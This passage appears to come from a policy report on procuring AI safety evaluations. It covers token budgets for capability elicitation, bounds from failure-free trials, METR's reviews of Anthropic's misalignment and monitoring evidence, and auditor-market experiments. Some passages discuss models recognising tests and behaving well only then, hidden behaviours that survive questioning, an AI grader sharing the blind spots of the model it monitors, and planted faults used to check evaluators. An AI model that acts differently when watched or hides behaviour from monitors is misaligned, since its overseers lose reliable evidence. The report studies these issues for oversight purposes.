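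Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, kept rising as token budgets grew well past the usual limits. Larger budgets also helped substantially in cybersecurity, but less on some other tests. Letting the model submit again improved results on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. Telling it whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and one of the software tests, where it could use the feedback to keep searching.

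Whether feedback makes a test more realistic depends on the threat. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an intrusion worked, so a test with feedback is fairly realistic. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may get no clear sign of whether they are working for weeks.

Newer models usually gained more from a large budget than older ones. A test suite with a fixed budget therefore tends to understate capability by more with each generation, even if the budget was generous when the evaluator wrote the suite. A framework contract that fixes the number of tokens for four years would have this problem. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against computing used instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the reader knows the model could do more with a larger budget.

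Running a model for longer can be cheap compared with paying the staff who set up the test. The larger cybersecurity set has 71 tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 17.75 billion tokens per model. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, that maximum would cost $35,500, about 12% of the lowest estimate for a level 1 audit. The actual bill would usually be smaller, because an attempt ends as soon as the model succeeds.

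The methods in this study were deliberately simple, so the scores are a lower bound on what the models can do. Skilled evaluators might get more out of the models with task-specific tools or further training. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to pay for further training. A model may have behaviour that no amount of questioning can expose unless the model itself is changed. Further training changes the model slightly, and it may then no longer respond to whatever kept the behaviour hidden. The argument shows that training can reveal more, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

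How much elicitation a buyer needs depends on which attackers the buyer is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether their testers try as hard as likely attackers would. One framework scored 75% on this criterion. In it, the developer promised further training, better prompts, tools and teams of cooperating models, and tied the effort to the attackers' resources. The framework lost marks because it did not specify those resources or how much computing the training would use. A buyer who asks bidders for "thorough elicitation" also leaves these amounts unspecified.

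### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose an evaluator tries to make a system misbehave *n* times and never succeeds. If the true failure rate is *r* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

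| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*, so an evaluator needs ten times as many trials to make it ten times smaller. Even 3,000 clean trials can't rule out 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. Whether that matters depends on the failure. Giving someone the wrong opening time is a nuisance, but giving someone a usable recipe for a nerve agent even once could be a disaster.

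The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, 300 trials with no detected failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%, not 1%.

Real trials are often less independent than the formula requires. An evaluator might reach 300 by running 30 prompts ten times each. If the model responds to a given prompt in the same way every time, the test contains only 30 separate trials, and the bound is 9.5%. In between, survey statisticians use a rough correction:

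effective trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of repeats of each prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5%. A contract that specifies "at least 300 trials" could therefore yield a bound anywhere from 1% to 9.5%.

Automated graders also make trials less independent, because a grader that misses one kind of failure misses it every time. *What Lies Beyond Perception* sets out a theory in which asking the same AI judge again adds nothing to what it can distinguish, and adding a similar judge helps little. The paper also cites evidence that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Evaluators are likely to learn more from a second grader from a different developer, or from a person who checks a sample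 of the marks, than from a thousand further trials marked by the same grader.

A model's ability to recognise tests is harder to correct for. If a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested, more trials only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary use, or examine the model's internals for signs that it recognises a test. Both cost more than writing extra questions, and the second needs access that a level 1 audit does not provide.

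### What withheld evidence changed

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on that document. The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

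The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version might have agreed on the overall rating and still trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter more with a later model, once limited ability no longer keeps the risk low.

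METR had much more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports, and concluded that the public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

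In both cases METR kept the headline rating but changed its view of the evidence or the margin of safety behind it. These are only one organisation's judgements of one company. Non-public documents have also led METR to reject a company's reasoning. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

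"Non-public access" can mean very different things. To review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is far less access than 11 weeks with a company's data, but a tender could describe both as access to confidential information.

Giving an evaluator access doesn't guarantee that anyone else can check its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and gain less assurance than METR did. Redactions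 mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where the withheld material was not important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

Nobody paid for any of this access. According to KSL, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies provide it with access and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research. A public buyer can't get deeper access just by paying an evaluator more. A bidder that offers white-box testing without the developer's agreement may be unable to deliver it.

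### How long a result lasts

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model, the software around it and the safeguards. METR published its two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, but they covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026. By 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two newer models, one in August or September and the other in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Neither had been released to the public, but staff can use a model inside the company before its release.

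Procurement adds to the delay. DSIT gave bidders a month to respond to one of its tenders, and a level 2 audit would then take several months. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the report arrives.

The sooner an audit goes out of date, the more each week of assurance costs. A $450,000 audit costs about $8,700 a week if it stays valid for a year, but $75,000 a week if an update makes it obsolete after six weeks. Some findings stay valid longer than others. A company's practices for approving releases or handling incidents change slowly, so evidence that its monitoring is weak may still apply after several new models.

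Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company at a frequency that matches how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring to track changes in day-to-day behaviour. Every certificate would state which model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if either changed materially. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, because even a small update can alter behaviour unexpectedly.

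### Where extra spending stops helping

The first few hundred trials reduce uncertainty far more than later ones. Going from 20 failure-free trials to 300 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate by 13 percentage points, while another 300 lower it by only half a point. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on some tests also level off as computing increases. But a flat curve may reflect a poor set-up more than a limit of the model, so an evaluator may learn more by changing the tools than by doubling the budget.

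In Anthropic's search for security incidents, a wrong assumption about where to look mattered more than the size of the search. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed another set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident when they scanned it in August.

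Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That result is still useful to a buyer, because it gives much better grounds for thinking that there were only four such incidents.

The scan would have been impractical without automation, because a person who spent five minutes on each flagged transcript would need more than 400 working years. But finding all four known incidents is limited evidence that the scan would catch an unknown one. By the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound, that result is compatible with a detection probability as low as 47%, even if the unknown incidents resemble the known ones. Claude was also judging the behaviour of Claude models, so it may have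 shared some of their blind spots.

Automation is clearly lowering the price of some tasks, such as reading transcripts or repeating a test, but it is less clear whether it is lowering the price of a given level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable software to reduce costs over time, but add that growing stakes may justify more computing and cancel the saving. McFadyen and colleagues similarly find that testing what newer models can do requires larger budgets. A public buyer that keeps its spending constant may get more testing each year without getting more assurance.

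## Experiments on how auditors are chosen and paid

A bigger budget improves an evaluation only if the evaluator spends the money looking for problems and reports what it finds. Researchers have run experiments on what makes auditors and other experts do this, but apparently not yet with AI auditors. The most informative experiment involved pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

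In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and made filing false reports grounds for a firm to lose its certificate.

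*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the regulator could learn very little from these audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them only just. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of plants were over the limit.

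The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half to follow new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
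| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

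Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported 29 percentage points more readings as compliant than the colleges found. The new rules cut that excess by 23 points, or about 80%.

These averages give a rough measure of audit quality if we assume that auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there. They reported about 35% of real violations under the old system and about 86% under the new rules. That gap is close to the one between the weak and strong evaluators in the earlier example, whose detection probabilities were 30% and 80%. About a third of "compliant" readings were false under the old system, compared with 8% under the new rules.

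Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audit visits. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator penalised plants. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants therefore responded to more honest reports where they had reason to fear a penalty. The size of the average reduction is less certain, because it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

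### What the higher fee contributed

The new rules nearly doubled the fee, but the experiment can't show whether the higher fee made auditors more honest. Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, and the sample was too small to test them one at a time. Duflo and colleagues could still narrow down the explanations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. The results therefore can't be due to better firms volunteering for the new scheme. Extra income alone can't explain them either, because a firm could have spent it on better work for all its clients.

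The evidence of a separate effect is clearest for paying auditors for accuracy. When this pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other plants. Average pay hadn't changed, so a higher fee can't explain the jump. But all the auditors in the scheme moved to the new pay at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of that year could explain it. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately when one of their plants had recently been back-checked.

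The higher fee seems to have mainly covered the cost of doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing the samples properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Even in the second year, an auditor could have earned more on a single audit by inventing the readings. An accurate auditor kept 26,500 of its 52,500 rupees after those costs, while one that skipped the sampling and ranked in the bottom quarter for accuracy kept all 35,000. Auditors probably did the work anyway because they feared losing future assignments or their certificate.

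Duflo and colleagues doubt that a higher fee alone would have achieved much. They argue that without checks, auditors would have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants. They cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. But they argue that random assignment is not enough either if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit. A bid below the cost of the promised work is therefore a warning to a public buyer of AI evaluations, but a high bid doesn't guarantee that the work will be done properly.

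### Later reforms in India and Italy

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported the study. Their adoption doesn't show that the rules worked as well statewide, when the regulator ran them instead of a research team.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so they don't yet ensure that fees will cover the cost of an auditor's work. They list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Experts quoted in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) said the scheme's integrity would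 depend on the auditors' independence.

A reform in Italy tested random assignment on a much larger scale. Italian mayors used to choose the professional auditors who review their towns' budgets. From 2012 to 2015, each town switched to a random draw when its auditor's three-year term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had already switched with towns still waiting. Debt repayments rose by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%. The money came mostly from better collection of property tax, not from spending cuts.

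The reform cut the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited from 31% to under 1%, and the share reappointed for a second term from 57% to 1%. The improvement was larger in towns whose last auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed, which suggests that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient.

Municipal auditing is in one respect closer to AI auditing than the Gujarat work is. Vannutelli points out that pollution reports are easy to back-check, whereas municipal auditors have a broader job that includes advising on the budget. Random assignment still improved the towns' finances, but the study did not measure the accuracy of the audits, and some of the improvement may have come from the new auditors' advice. The reform also met opposition, and in December 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

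### A laboratory market for expert services

The credence-goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues separately tested several remedies a buyer might try. The 936 participants played buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. Each buyer needed either a minor or a major service but didn't know which. The seller did know, and could save money by supplying the minor service to someone who needed the major one.

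The researchers varied four conditions:

- Under liability, the seller had to supply a service that was good enough.
- Under verifiability, the buyer could see which service the seller had supplied, and the seller could charge only for that one.
- Reputation meant that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition meant that buyers could compare several sellers' prices.

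The table shows the results of adding each condition alone and of combining liability with competition. Prices are in the experiment's own currency. The last column shows the share of the maximum gains from trade that participants achieved.

| Condition | Average price paid | Buyers who needed the major service but got the minor one | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.08 | 53% | 18% |
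| Liability | 7.77 | Ruled out | 84% |
| Verifiability | 6.44 | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 7.14 | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 5.35 | 73% | 13% |
| Liability and competition | 5.42 | Ruled out | 92% |

Competition cut the price by about a quarter. Service was already poor without competition. Inadequate service appears to have become more common with it, but that difference is not statistically significant, and across all the conditions Dulleck and colleagues found that competition neither improved nor worsened quality.

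Sellers who charged more for the major service were less likely to withhold it from buyers who needed it, and the link was stronger under competition. A low price leaves the seller little or no profit on the major service, so supplying the minor one is more tempting. This suggests that buyers who chose the lowest price, as about two-thirds did when competition was the only condition, tended to end up with the worse sellers. It doesn't prove that paying a given seller more would have improved its work, because the sellers set their own prices.

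The strongest evidence for price competition comes from the market that combined it with liability, where buyers got adequate service at a low price. But the experimenters made inadequate service impossible, which no contract can do. Dulleck and colleagues note that real liability requires an outcome that a court can verify. A buyer of an AI evaluation would have to show that a competent evaluator would have found the missed hazard. Sellers in this experimental market also earned less on average than they would have by staying out. Sixteen rounds were too few to show whether good suppliers would eventually leave.

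Verifiability did almost nothing for quality. Its nearest equivalent in an AI contract is a timesheet that proves how many days the evaluator worked.

Reputation worked poorly too, perhaps because buyers knew only their own history with a seller and often couldn't tell whether it had cheated them. A buyer who needed only the minor service learned nothing about how the seller would have treated someone who needed the major one. Reputation had a much larger effect in simpler experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers always noticed poor quality. When an AI evaluator reports no hazards, the buyer may likewise be unable to tell whether it did the work properly.

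Even with none of the four conditions in place, 27% of sellers supplied the right service in every round. But the sellers learned each buyer's needs for free, while an AI evaluator has to spend money to find out whether there is a hazard. The experiment is therefore better evidence about honesty than about the effort evaluators would put into looking for hazards.

### Choosing the auditor and rewarding past work

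Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran experimental markets in which either a company's managers or its investors hired and fired the auditor. Auditors violated their independence significantly less often when investors had this power, and participants' total gains also rose. The experiment comes closer than the Gujarat study to isolating the effect of who hires and fires the auditor. A public body that commissions an AI evaluation to supervise a developer is in much the same position as the investors.

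Changing auditors regularly is a weaker remedy, at least for public confidence. In an experiment reported in *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, non-professional investors trusted an auditor about equally whether the company had to replace the whole firm every five years or only the partner in charge. They trusted the auditor more when the company had a stronger audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit). The experiment did not measure how independent the auditors actually were.

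A buyer can also use the prospect of future contracts to encourage good work. US agencies have long had to record how contractors perform and consider those records when they award new work, while EU rules for years mostly prohibited this for fear of favouring local incumbents. *Past Performance and Entry in Procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) tested whether using such records shuts out newcomers. In the experiment, two firms competed on price in three successive auctions, and each winner chose whether to pay for high quality. A firm that had just delivered high quality had an advantage in the next auction because the buyer would pay it more than it bid. Before the last auction, a third firm with lower costs decided whether to enter.

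When newcomers started with a score of zero, quality rose but fewer of them entered. When they started with a positive score, quality and entry could both rise above their levels in a market without scores, and the buyer paid little or no more. Butler and colleagues had not expected this and could not fully explain it. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a government that wants good work and a larger pool of AI evaluators should not treat a firm with no record like a firm with a bad one.

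The closest evidence to a real-world trial comes from a large Italian utility company that stopped awarding contracts on price alone and began to count suppliers' past performance. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) found that the share of audited items on which suppliers met the standard rose from 25% to 90%, with no significant overall change in prices. Suppliers bid lower at first, to win contracts on which they could earn a score, and higher once they had a good reputation. This is the most direct experimental support for moving away from price-only awards, but it comes from a single company and from work that inspectors could mark against a checklist.

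### What carries over to AI evaluations

A public buyer that commissions its own AI evaluations already chooses and pays the evaluator, so two of the Gujarat changes, random assignment and the central fund, apply mainly to auditee-pays arrangements such as New York's bias audits. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the auditee still pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) and Brundage and colleagues both propose loosening that financial tie, but neither proposal has been tested. The other Gujarat changes, an adequate fee, back-checks and pay for accuracy, remain relevant to the public buyer, but Duflo and colleagues could not establish their separate effects experimentally.

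Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare it with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be checked in a similar way. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model with the same settings, and a large difference in scores would suggest a mistake or a false report. It is harder to check whether the first evaluator chose the right tests, tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or judged a worrying answer correctly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found AI auditors lack shared standards, so two careful, competent teams could disagree.

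A back-check also misses shallow testing, the failure that a low price is most likely to cause. Gujarat's auditors reported numbers that nobody had measured, and repeating the measurements exposed them. But if an AI evaluator runs a shallow test and reports the results honestly, another team that repeats the test will get the same clean result. To expose low effort, the second team has to search harder or differently, which costs more. If a buyer pays £50,000 for each evaluation and has a thorough £250,000 evaluation done on one system in five, the checks add an average of £50,000 per system and double the bill.

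The second team also needs different blind spots, so it should not grade answers with the same AI model as the first.

Paying AI safety evaluators for accuracy could backfire if the buyer copied the Gujarat formula, which rewarded auditors for agreeing with a second team's back-check. An evaluator that found a hazard the second team had missed would look inaccurate and lose money. The buyer could avoid this by asking for the evidence behind each disagreement.

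A buyer could plant flaws so that it knows what evaluators should find. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. They treat back-checks as a good substitute for this in a factory. Planting flaws may be easier with AI, because a buyer can train a hidden fault into a copy of an open-weight model and send it to several evaluators. The results would show only how well the evaluators find faults of the planted kind, and those who suspected a test might work harder than usual.

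Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year and 34 in the second, all certified for the same kind of plant. AI evaluators are more specialised. Randomly choosing among three would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but it could assign a cyber expert to examine a pathogen risk unless the buyer ran a separate draw for each field.

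A government could test whether more expensive evaluations detect more flaws by giving models with planted flaws to cheap and expensive evaluators. If cheap evaluators detected the flaws 30% of the time and expensive ones 80%, about 12 evaluations at each price would be enough to show the difference, according to the earlier formula for uplift studies. At £50,000 for each cheap evaluation and £250,000 for each expensive one, the test would cost £3.6 million, less than DSIT's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities. If the rates were 50% and 60%, the government would need about 385 evaluations at each price, which no current testing budget could cover.

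## Evidence from government audit markets and other public contracts

Governments have bought financial audits from private firms for decades, and inspectors have reviewed many of those audits to check whether the firms did the work. Inspectors have also recorded how public works contractors and vehicle testers performed. These records come from real contracts, but few buyers chose their award method at random, so other differences between buyers may explain some of the results.

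### How American grant recipients bought their audits

In the United States, towns, colleges, housing authorities and other bodies that spend federal grants must have that spending audited. Most hire a private certified public accountant (CPA), so the body being audited is also the buyer. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. Its 1986 report *CPA Audit Quality* found that accountants fell short of professional standards on 34% of these audits.

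A congressional committee chairman then asked whether the way public bodies bought their audits affected the quality. GAO sent a questionnaire to 210 grant recipients for *CPA Audit Quality* (1987), and 70% replied. It matched their answers with verdicts on the same audits, mostly from federal inspectors who had examined the auditors' working papers. An audit was acceptable only if the auditor had done and documented nearly all the required work in every major part of it and had reported any serious problems found.

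A panel of more than 20 experts helped GAO define four good purchasing practices. The table shows how often audits were unacceptable when buyers did and did not follow each one.

| Practice | Minimum requirement | Unacceptable without it | Unacceptable with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Try to identify at least two possible bidders | 59% | 21% |
| Solicitation | Tell bidders at least four things about the job, such as the standards to follow | 55% | 25% |
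| Technical evaluation | Consider at least three technical factors besides cost | 49% | 23% |
| Written agreement | Sign a contract with specific terms on the work, timing and legal duties | 45% | 24% |
| All four | | 46% | 17% |

The largest gap is for competition, so the study does not support avoiding competition as a way to get better audits. A Pennsylvania college got an unacceptable audit after using the same firm for over 15 years without seeking other bids. A California city also got one after only telephoning its previous auditor to ask for a proposal.

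Choosing on price also led to bad audits. A small housing authority in Georgia asked five firms to fill in a form that had a space for the price but none for qualifications. The lowest bidder won and did unacceptable work. He later told GAO that he probably would not have won if the authority had considered experience, because he knew little about auditing housing authorities.

A state human services department in the Denver region asked five bidders for evidence of quality, including staff CVs, references and a proposed approach, but then seems to have chosen almost entirely on cost. The inspector found that the winner's low bid had not allowed for enough hours of work, and advised federal officials not to rely on the audit at all.

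These cases show how a low price can lead to a poor audit, but not how often it does, because GAO selected them from buyers that had not followed all four practices. The percentages may partly reflect audit size, because small audits were often poorly done as well as poorly procured. Only 17% of buyers paying between $1,000 and $10,000 followed all four practices, compared with 76% of those paying between $10,000 and $75,000. Small audits also tended to go to small firms, which had more trouble meeting the standards.

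In GAO's figures, buyers paying under $10,000 made up about 79% of those that missed at least one practice and about 18% of those that followed all four. If 56% of audits under $10,000 were unacceptable and only 8% of the larger ones were, size alone would produce the whole gap between the 46% and 17% rates of unacceptable audits. That is an extreme assumption, but a smaller difference between small and large audits would still explain part of the gap. GAO also relied on the buyers' own accounts of what they had done. In addition, a well-run organisation may both buy carefully and keep books that are easy to audit.

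### What inspectors found twenty years later

The largest check of such audits since then is the *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007) by the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, a body made up mainly of federal inspectors general. The council drew a random sample of 208 from more than 38,000 "single audits", which cover both an organisation's accounts and its use of federal money.

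| Federal money spent by the audited body | Acceptable | Limited reliability | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million or more | 63.5% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| $500,000 to $50 million | 48.2% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| All, weighted | 48.6% | 16.0% | 35.5% |

The overall failure rate was close to the 34% that GAO found in 1986, although the two reviews covered different sets of audits and the later one had a middle category. The results were much better by value, with acceptable audits covering 92.9% of the federal money in the sample. A similar figure would be less reassuring to a buyer of AI evaluations, because a system with a small budget can still do a great deal of harm.

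In about 60% of audits, the auditor had not documented compliance tests for at least some of the grant rules. The auditor may have done the tests without recording them, but a reader can't tell. A rarer but more serious fault was that the report wrongly listed at least one major programme as having had the full audit that major programmes require. This happened in 9.4% of the large audits and 6.3% of the others. The equivalent in AI would be a report that lists cyber risk as tested when the evaluator only tested for biological risk.

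The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency thought a lack of professional care contributed to most of the deficiencies. It also found that auditors were inconsistent in how many transactions they tested, since neither the law nor the auditing standards set a minimum. The project aimed to measure quality and recommend improvements, so it can't show whether low fees caused the deficiencies.

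The council's sample suggests that size probably does not account for everything GAO found. The failure rate was 12 percentage points higher for the smaller bodies, far less than the 48 points needed to explain GAO's whole result. The comparison is rough, because the council divided its sample by federal spending rather than by audit fee, and many of its "smaller" bodies would have counted as large buyers in 1987.

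### Fixed fees, hours and contract terms

*Auditor Tenure, Fixed Fee Contracts, and the Supply of Substandard Single Audits* (Copley and Doucet, 1993) examined whether audits of federal assistance programmes met professional standards. Violations were more common under fixed-fee contracts, and significantly less common where the contract allowed legal or administrative remedies for substandard work.

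Copley and Doucet also found that the risk of a substandard audit rose with the length of the relationship between auditor and client. GAO, however, recommended contracts of about five years, because the auditor learns how the organisation works and the buyer saves the cost of repeated tenders. These findings are compatible if the organisation invites new bids when the contract ends, as GAO advised. The higher risk may come from clients that never look for another auditor, like the Pennsylvania college. None of these contract terms was assigned at random, and a buyer that insists on legal remedies may be stricter in other ways too.

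Copley and Doucet linked more competition with better audits in a companion article from the same year, *The Impact of Competition on the Quality of Governmental Audits*. This finding fits GAO's result and has the same limitation, since a buyer that attracts several bids may also choose more carefully among them.

Audit quality also seems to depend on the time the auditor spends. Deis and Giroux scored Texas school audits using a weighted list of 19 deficiencies and found that quality was associated with audit hours, according to Pinto's *The impact of procurement practices in the municipality auditing market*. A low bid is therefore most worrying when it means fewer hours.

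### Cases where lower fees did no visible harm

Until 1993, Florida municipalities could not see bidders' prices in the early stages of choosing an auditor. *The introduction of price competition in a municipal audit market* (2005), by Jensen and Payne, found that after the state lifted this restriction, fees fell and work moved from the Big 6 accounting firms to smaller firms already established in the municipal market.

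Jensen and Payne conclude that the main effect was to make good audits more affordable. They assume that audit offices with more experience in the field do better work, because they did not measure quality from the audit files. Florida also let buyers consider price earlier, which is a much smaller change than requiring them to take the lowest bid. The closest equivalent in AI would be a buyer moving work from a famous consultancy to a cheaper specialist.

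Jensen and Payne, in a separate study summarised by Pinto, surveyed municipal managers about how they bought audits. Organisations with a greater need to control their managers tended to have better-developed purchasing practices, and those practices tended to lead them to auditors with more expertise in the sector. Here too, expertise is a proxy for quality. Since the organisations that most needed a good audit also tended to buy most carefully, it is hard to separate the effect of the purchasing method from the effect of wanting a good audit.

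In Pinto's survey of Portuguese municipalities, most of those that responded chose their auditor on the lowest price. Finance heads thought better of their audits when the audits cost more and when the purchase had been more sophisticated, for example because it gave weight to factors other than price. But only 57 of Portugal's 308 municipalities gave usable answers, and the respondents were judging auditors that their own municipality had hired. Pinto accepts that the data can't prove that using several criteria leads to better audits. More sophisticated purchases were associated with lower fees, so buyers may not have to pay more for an audit if they use a better purchasing process.

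In Sweden, 72% of municipalities choose the lowest bid, according to research by Tagesson and colleagues that Pinto cites. *Do audit firm and audit costs/fees influence earnings management in Swedish municipalities?* found no obvious positive relationship between fees and audit quality. It measured quality by whether municipalities manipulated their reported results, and manipulation was generally more likely where fees were higher. Auditors may charge more when the accounts look risky, so this doesn't show that expensive audits encourage manipulation. But the study gives buyers no reason to use the fee as a measure of quality.

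A high fee can also reflect a lack of rivals. Hackenbrack and Shor (2012), in *Auditor Preference*, model an auction in which the cheapest auditor wins and each firm's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between *c* − *θ* and *c* + *θ*. With *n* bidders, the expected price is

price = *c* − *θ* × (*n* − 3) / (*n* + 1)

If the average cost *c* is £100,000 and *θ* is £30,000, the expected price is £110,000 with two bidders and £90,000 with five. The firms' costs come from the same range in both cases, so with two bidders the buyer pays £20,000 more for the same work.

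If the buyer cares about value as well as price, the best firm can charge more than its closest rival, by up to the extra value it offers. Suppose a specialist's test costs £60,000 to run and is worth £100,000 more to the buyer than a generalist's, and the generalist can't bid below £40,000. The specialist can win at any price below £140,000. If a second specialist of equal skill and cost enters, the price falls to about £60,000.

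Hackenbrack and Shor found that municipal audit fees fell as the number of viable competitors increased and rose with the winner's advantage over its rivals. Local firms earned 13% more than others, all else equal. The study is about fees, so it doesn't show whether the cheaper audits were worse. Only a few groups can test AI systems for some risks, and the study suggests that bringing in another capable evaluator could lower the price without making the tests less thorough.

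### Cheap contracts and late audits in England

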